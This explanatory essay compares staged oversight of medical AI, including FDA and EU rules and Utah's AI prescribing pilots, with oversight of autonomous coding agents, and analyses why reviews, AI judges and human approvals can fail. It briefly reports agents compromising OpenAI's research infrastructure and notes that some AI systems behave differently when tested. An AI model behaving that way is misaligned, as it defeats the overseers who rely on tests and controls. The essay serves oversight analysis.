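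Checking a sample of results, even a large one, mainly protects future patients. A woman whose image isn't in the sample still gets a result that nobody has checked, so a programme can't count sampling as human review of her case.

### Approval for one job at a time

Regulators generally approve a medical AI for a particular use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has separate device types for software that marks suspicious areas, software that helps a doctor judge how suspicious a finding is, and software that moves urgent images up the queue. Makers of the first two have to show that doctors read images better with the software. Makers of queue-sorting software have to show that it triages effectively, for example by getting urgent images to clinicians sooner. That evidence wouldn't justify leaving the other images unread.

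When the FDA authorised IDx-DR, an autonomous eye-screening system, it created another device type with different requirements. The maker has to show that the software itself is accurate and that the intended staff can operate it properly.

In the European Union, certification covers a device's intended purpose, which the manufacturer defines in its instructions and other documents. Anyone who changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market generally takes on the manufacturer's legal duties. A hospital that buys software to advise radiologists would therefore usually take on those duties if it let the software clear images alone.

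Article 14 of the EU's AI Act adds a duty to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The people overseeing a system must be able to remain aware of automation bias and to override or stop the system. The article doesn't require a person to check every result. Awareness is also a weak safeguard, since general warnings have done little to stop clinicians from following wrong advice. The Act's original timetable applied these duties to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year.

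A screening programme can be stricter than the device regulator. The NHS requires two human readers for each mammogram, as the Google study noted in March 2026, so a service can't replace one of them with AI in routine care even if the software is approved for that job. Research such as the EDITH trial can test whether the rule should change.

Software updates are hard to fit into this system because the product may change after the evaluation that justified its approval. The Google researchers favour predetermined change control plans, in which the regulator and manufacturer agree in advance which changes the manufacturer may make and how it must test them. Such a plan could cover a new threshold for a new machine, but it shouldn't cover a move from advising readers to replacing them, because that changes what the evidence has to prove.

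### AI prescribing in Utah

Utah is testing a much faster move towards autonomy. In a one-year pilot that ends in October 2027, an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the second stage, which runs to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards each day. From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample.

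In Liu and Liu's scheme, the important boundary comes after the 100th patient, when the AI starts to act without a person authorising each case. By the rule of three, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3% after 100 patients without one, or 0.6% after 500. If 10,000 people then used the system, a rate of 0.6% would mean 60 serious errors.

Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. This figure is hard to interpret because two good doctors may choose different creams for the same patient, so a disagreement isn't necessarily an error. Agreement can also be misleadingly high if clinicians see the recommendation before deciding for themselves. The figure would be more informative if physicians chose a treatment before comparing it with the AI's choice, as in silent running.

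One of Utah's other prescribing pilots, by Legion Health, shows how such tests can work. According to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, clinicians review the first 250 renewal requests in advance and must agree with the AI on more than 98% of them. They review the next 1,000 afterwards, with a threshold of 99%. An AI whose true agreement rate was 96% would have only about a 3% chance of passing the first test, so the test is fairly good at stopping a system that often disagrees with clinicians. It is much weaker against rare, serious errors, since finding none in 250 cases is still consistent with a true rate as high as 1.2%.

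A large total number of cases can also conceal gaps in the evidence. Doctronic's AI, which renews prescriptions for chronic conditions, could originally advance to the next stage after 250 prescriptions of any kind. Most of those might have been for a few common drugs, leaving almost no evidence about the others. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that each group of medications now needs its own 250. The same problem arises in breast screening when a system moves to a new role based on images mostly from one make of machine.

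Doctronic's progress has been slow. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the state's medical licensing board recommended suspending the pilot, arguing that renewals require a clinical reassessment. Eleven of the board's 14 members had signed a letter of concern, and the state replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). In early November, more than a year after the pilot began, a clinician was still authorising every request. The state's policy is that pilots advance "on evidence, not on schedule", and the AI has at least not gained autonomy just because time passed.

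### Is it reasonable to start with so little evidence?

Results from a small number of patients can't prove that Nolla's system is safe, so the pilot relies on other safeguards. The AI can prescribe only preapproved treatments applied to the skin, and it can't treat severe acne. Patients in Utah's pilots can ask for a human at any time, and the AI must pass any case that raises a safety concern to a person. A licensed physician is responsible for each prescription, and the company must have insurance or enough money of its own to cover claims. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also forbids Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service.

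These limits reduce the harm from errors more than the number of errors. Someone whose treatment fails or irritates the skin will usually notice within weeks and can see a doctor, whereas a woman with a missed breast cancer may not find out for years. Most of the AI's mistakes should be minor and reversible, though it could still mistake a more serious skin disease for acne, which would take longer to notice.

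Testing beforehand also has limits. To show that serious errors are rarer than 1 in 10,000, Nolla would need about 30,000 patients without a serious error. A regulator that demanded this before the first prescription would in practice ban the system, and some patients would wait longer for treatment or go without. For a low-risk treatment, it is reasonable to start under supervision and collect the evidence during use.

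The supervision could loosen more slowly. In the second stage, a physician still reviews every prescription, so dropping advance approval probably saves the physician little time. Its main benefit is that patients get their prescriptions sooner. Utah could have kept advance approval for all 500 patients. Patients would have waited a little longer, but any serious error the physician noticed would have done no harm.

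The weekly sample also has to be large enough to find serious errors quickly. If 1% of prescriptions contained a serious error and a physician checked 50 a week, the physician would have about a 40% chance of finding one in the first week and a 92% chance within five weeks. If the error rate were 1 in 1,000, the checks could easily find none for months.

Utah may soon define these stages in law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft, published on 24 November 2026, that divides clinical AI into three classes according to what it does before a clinician decides. An assistive system takes no action without a clinician's decision. A directive system acts before a clinician decides, under an approved protocol. An integrated autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review. Checking only a sample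 of results, or checking a result after it has reached the patient, doesn't count as meaningful review. By that standard, Nolla's patients have meaningful review only in the first stage. Directive and integrated autonomous systems could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state, like the one Nolla has now.

The draft would also require hospitals to record which version of each tool they use, its class, and when a clinician must review its output. That would help prevent a tool from being used for a new job without a deliberate decision. State permission doesn't settle whether federal rules apply, however. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot raises the question of whether the system is a medical device that needs FDA review.

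Utah can end a pilot at any time and for any reason, and the ordinary rules then apply again. A breast screening programme that stopped using second readers would find it much harder to go back, because after a few years many of those readers might have retired or moved to other work. A programme therefore needs a plan for restoring double reading before giving it up.

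## Which lessons hold for general-purpose AI given more autonomy?

An AI agent is a system, usually based on a large language model, that carries out a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Software companies already let agents write much of their code and must decide how much of it people should check. Traditionally, a programmer writes a change, automated tests check it, and a colleague reviews it before it goes live. An agent can take over any part of this process, so most of the roles in cancer screening have a fairly close equivalent in software development.

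| Agent's job | Nearest screening role | What an evaluation must show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suggests code that a programmer accepts or rejects | Concurrent adviser | Programmers write better code with the suggestions, or equally good code in less time |
| Reviews changes that people have already approved | Extra check | The additional bugs found justify the time spent on false alarms |
| Replaces one of two reviewers | Second reader | The remaining reviewer and the AI catch as many bugs as two people did |
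| Chooses which changes people review | Rule-out triage | People would have found very few serious bugs in the changes that nobody reads |
| Writes and releases changes without review | Sole reader | Bugs that reach users are no more frequent or harmful than under human review |

The comparison between screening AI and coding agents is inexact. A screening AI judges images it didn't make, but a coding agent produces work that someone then has to check. The agent can introduce new faults as well as overlook existing ones, and the same model may both write and review the work.

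### Autonomy as a choice

Researchers have proposed several scales of agent autonomy. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), some rank agents by how well they perform tasks, some by the agent's role towards the user, and others by the user's role towards the agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. The examples below apply these levels to code.

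| Level | User's role | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | The programmer plans and writes the code, and asks the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and the programmer can take over any part of it |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and writes the code, and asks the programmer for advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or needs permission for an important action |
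| 5 | Observer | The programmer can read the agent's log and switch it off, but nothing else |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a choice developers make separately from the agent's capability. Developers can require a very capable agent to ask before every action, or let a weaker one run unattended if its task is simple enough. Screening services have used versions of Transpara both to advise radiologists and to decide how many of them read an image, which supports this view. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) likewise gives the same AI different levels of autonomy for different tasks.

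However, the scheme covers only the user who asked for the work and leaves out the colleague who reviews the code afterwards. A level 5 agent whose changes all go to a careful reviewer may be safer than a level 3 agent whose code is deployed without review. The user in this scheme can also be another AI, so a level 4 agent needn't have a human approver. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a feature of the coding tool Codex that leaves the final approval of some actions to a separate reviewing agent.

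Level 4 is in effect a form of rule-out triage, because the agent refers some decisions to a person and acts on the rest. An evaluation therefore has to examine the actions the agent took without asking. Measuring only how well people handle its requests would miss the worst failures. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may find it hard to recognise which actions are important enough to need approval. They also argue that an agent that needs only a simple approval to do something dangerous is about as risky as one that needs none.

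"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" proposes finding an agent's level through an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate is below a chosen threshold, a user gives it approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on until it passes. The least help it needs to pass determines its level. This is a sensible way to measure how much help an agent needs, but it doesn't measure how much damage the agent does when it fails. The test user may also pay more attention than a programmer approving the fiftieth request of the day.

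### Which success rate matters?

OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves finished models to users. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the agents may have improved less than these figures suggest.

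Other companies measure different things. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind found people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's own report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), concludes that AI has automated some parts of AI research but people remain involved. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) reports that Anthropic's AI model, Claude, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Claude itself supplied some of the ratings behind the figure.

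An adviser that succeeds 46% of the time can be very useful. Suppose a task takes a programmer three hours, checking the agent's attempt takes *c* hours, and the programmer redoes every failed attempt from scratch. If the agent's success rate is *p*, delegating takes the programmer *c* + 3 × (1 − *p*) hours on average, so it saves time whenever *c* is less than 3*p*. Checking therefore has to take less than 83 minutes at a success rate of 46%, and less than 45 minutes at 25%.

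This calculation assumes that the programmer notices every failure. If programmers notice nine in ten, about five of every 100 tasks end in an unnoticed failure. If nobody checks, up to 54 do. Some of those 54 may be harmless because the agent stops and reports that it is stuck, while others may produce code that looks right but isn't. For a system acting alone, the most important measures are how often it fails without anyone noticing and how much harm those failures do. None of the companies' figures measures either. Even the 79% for monitoring training runs doesn't distinguish missed problems from false alarms, which screening studies always report separately.

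Averages can also hide unreliable behaviour. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The table shows how the five best models did.

| Measure | Result for the top five models |
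| --- | --- |
| Correct on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| At least one success in four, by family | 100% |
| Consistently correct, by family | 85.8% on average (80.5% to 92.4%) |

The middle row applies to an adviser whose user can easily recognise a correct answer, because the user can discard failures and ask again. If the user can't, the single-try figure is a better guide. The last row is the closest match for a system acting alone, since nobody discards its wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that some model had got wrong, so these models probably fail less often on ordinary easy questions. Most of the remaining errors involved reading images, which matters less for code.

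A small error rate per step matters much more in a long task. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time has only a 54% chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake, assuming its errors are independent and it never corrects them. To have a 90% chance over 100 steps, it would have to get each step right 99.9% of the time.

In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), the models' average scores hardly changed when the researchers repeated their tests (the correlation between runs was at least 0.98). But only 80% of the individual tests gave the same verdict in all three runs. A company choosing between models can rely on the average, but a customer whose database an agent is about to change depends on a single run, whose result is less predictable.

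### When the checker makes the same mistakes

Like a second reader in screening, a code reviewer adds value only by catching errors the first check missed. Suppose agents leave 100 serious bugs in their code, and a reviewing model catches 80% of bugs in general. If its errors are independent of the agents', 20 bugs remain. But the agents missed all 100, and a similar model may have trouble detecting the same bugs. If it catches only half of them, 50 remain, even though it still catches 80% of bugs in general.

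Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were substantially more correlated between models that shared a developer or a base architecture, and between models that were individually more accurate. Replacing a reviewing model with a better one may therefore improve the review less than expected. The study mainly measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. This is evidence of shared reasoning errors, but it doesn't directly show how many of one model's bugs another would miss.

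Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied models that judge other systems' work. Across ten judges, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, and the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The standard formula for *n* equally correlated judges gives the same result:

effective number of judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

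With this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide less information than five independent ones. In up to 28% of the comparisons that Hossain and colleagues made, one system appeared significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored the judges' shared errors. Agreement among several AI reviewers can therefore make a change look much safer than it is.

Using a different kind of model may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper models built for grading. Both kinds made many of the same errors, even when the researchers used more expensive versions. Some of these may not have been errors, because the human graders who supplied the reference answers sometimes disagreed with each other.

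Automated tests can catch bugs that every model overlooks when reading code. But if the agent writes both the code and the tests and misunderstands the task, both may contain the same mistake. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure each judge's accuracy and identify shared errors. For code, these examples should include bugs the company's own agents have left behind. A set of human-written bugs could make an AI reviewer look better than it will be in practice.

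Errors that an AI shares with human reviewers do less harm in triage. If a human reviewer would also have missed any bugs in the code changes an AI clears, skipping the review lets no additional bugs through. The same is true of rule-out triage of mammograms.

### What users do as they gain experience

Anthropic analysed millions of interactions with its models, including those with its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, Claude Code asks users to approve each action, but they can choose to approve everything automatically. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval about 20% of the time, while users with 750 sessions used it more than 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9%, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki.

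This pattern looks like a move from approving every step to supervising the whole task. Interruptions may rise simply because users who no longer see approval requests can stop a bad action only by interrupting. The figures also compare people with different amounts of experience, and those who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it before reaching 750 sessions. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's text, adds that some users may just be changing the default setting to suit their preferences.

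Resilient Cyber also reports that users approved 93% of permission requests. This could mean that 93% of the actions were fine, or that users had stopped reading the requests. To tell which, researchers would have to measure how users respond when the AI is wrong, as in the experiments on automation bias in radiology. A company could insert harmless but clearly wrong requests into ordinary work, count how many users approve them, and compare new users with experienced ones.

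The difficulty of the tasks a model can complete doesn't show how often it would do serious damage as an unsupervised agent. Anthropic's conclusion that the freedom users give its models "lags behind what they can handle" is premature because it rests partly on task difficulty.

### Where the medical comparison breaks down

A screening AI answers one question about each woman, but a coding agent may fix a spelling mistake and then redesign a payment system, so it has no single threshold to adjust and no obvious equivalent of sensitivity. The Rundown AI reports that researchers at OpenAI still criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop", a kind of weakness that a simple success rate can easily miss. A safety record also applies only to the kinds of task it covers. Thousands of harmless spelling corrections are almost no evidence that an agent can safely redesign a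 payment system. For the same reason, Utah made its prescribing AI qualify separately for each group of drugs.

Screening studies can usually find out who was right from a biopsy or later symptoms, but badly designed code may work for years and then fail without anyone tracing the failure to the original change. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier account of its agents' work, used an AI classifier to judge success and excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If agents failed more often on those tasks, the published success rates are too high. The account also found that over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

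Software is also easier to evaluate in some ways. A company can give several agents the same task, or repeat it under different rules for human review, whereas nobody can rerun a woman's screening after treating her cancer. Many software faults appear within hours, and programmers can often undo a bad change quickly.

New models arrive much faster than new mammography software. Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between 13 October and 18 November 2026, an average of one every 12 days. The four balanced speed and depth differently, so a company didn't have to adopt each one. But to show by the rule of three that a new model causes serious errors in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks, a company would have to check 3,000 tasks and find none, which means checking 250 a day to finish in 12 days. Feng and colleagues suggest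 that an independent body certify each agent for a maximum level of autonomy. A change to the model, its instructions, its tools or its working environment could invalidate the certificate, although minor updates might qualify for a faster review.

Failures can also spread from one piece of work to another. A missed cancer in one woman doesn't cause a missed cancer in the next, but a faulty piece of code can break other programs that depend on it. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three AI-written mathematics manuscripts in October 2026 because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. Linked failures also weaken statistical evidence, because the rule of three assumes independent cases. If 300 successful runs consist of ten tasks repeated 30 times each, and success depends mainly on the task, they provide little more evidence than one run of each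 task.

Some AI systems may behave differently when tested, which makes good test results weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

### Is medical-style staging too slow?

MASAI took nearly five years to report its interval cancer results. If evaluations of coding agents took that long, hardly anyone would still be using the products tested by the time the results came out. Progress may also be speeding up. According to The Rundown AI, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in a later METR post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

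According to *Anthropic Measures AI Agent Autonomy in Real-World Use* (2026), Anthropic wants policymakers to focus on people's ability to intervene rather than on rigid controls, and it stresses monitoring after release. Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from lighter rules, but its argument has some merit because a fixed series of approvals could keep people using an older, less reliable model while a better one is under review.

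The case for staging is that some mistakes would be too serious to discover in use. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Feng and colleagues think the risks of fully autonomous agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but see a better case for agents confined to a closed environment. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts their five levels and requires stricter controls at the higher ones.

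OpenAI's experience suggests that a company can impose restrictions quickly. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down the service it used for training. It also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. On 7 August it restricted its Astra model further because of early evidence of dangerous hacking ability. Over the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59% in the workloads OpenAI analysed, but increased use of other models offset about 85% of the decline. Restricting one model therefore didn't leave most of the freed computing power idle, but did little to slow the company's work as a whole.

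Staging can be faster for software than for cancer screening, where missed cancers take years to appear. For code changes that programmers can easily undo, a company could run an agent silently for a few days, then let it make changes that people review, and finally cut review of the simplest ones to a random sample. It would need to repeat these steps for each new model, but it could reuse the same tasks and tests.

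The argument for speed is much weaker when an agent could do irreversible harm, such as by deleting medical records or shutting down a power grid. Showing that such failures are rarer than one in a million would take about three million independent cases without a failure, and no company is likely to collect that many before the next model arrives. Companies should therefore keep requiring a person's approval for these actions and regularly test whether the approvers still notice when the agent is wrong.
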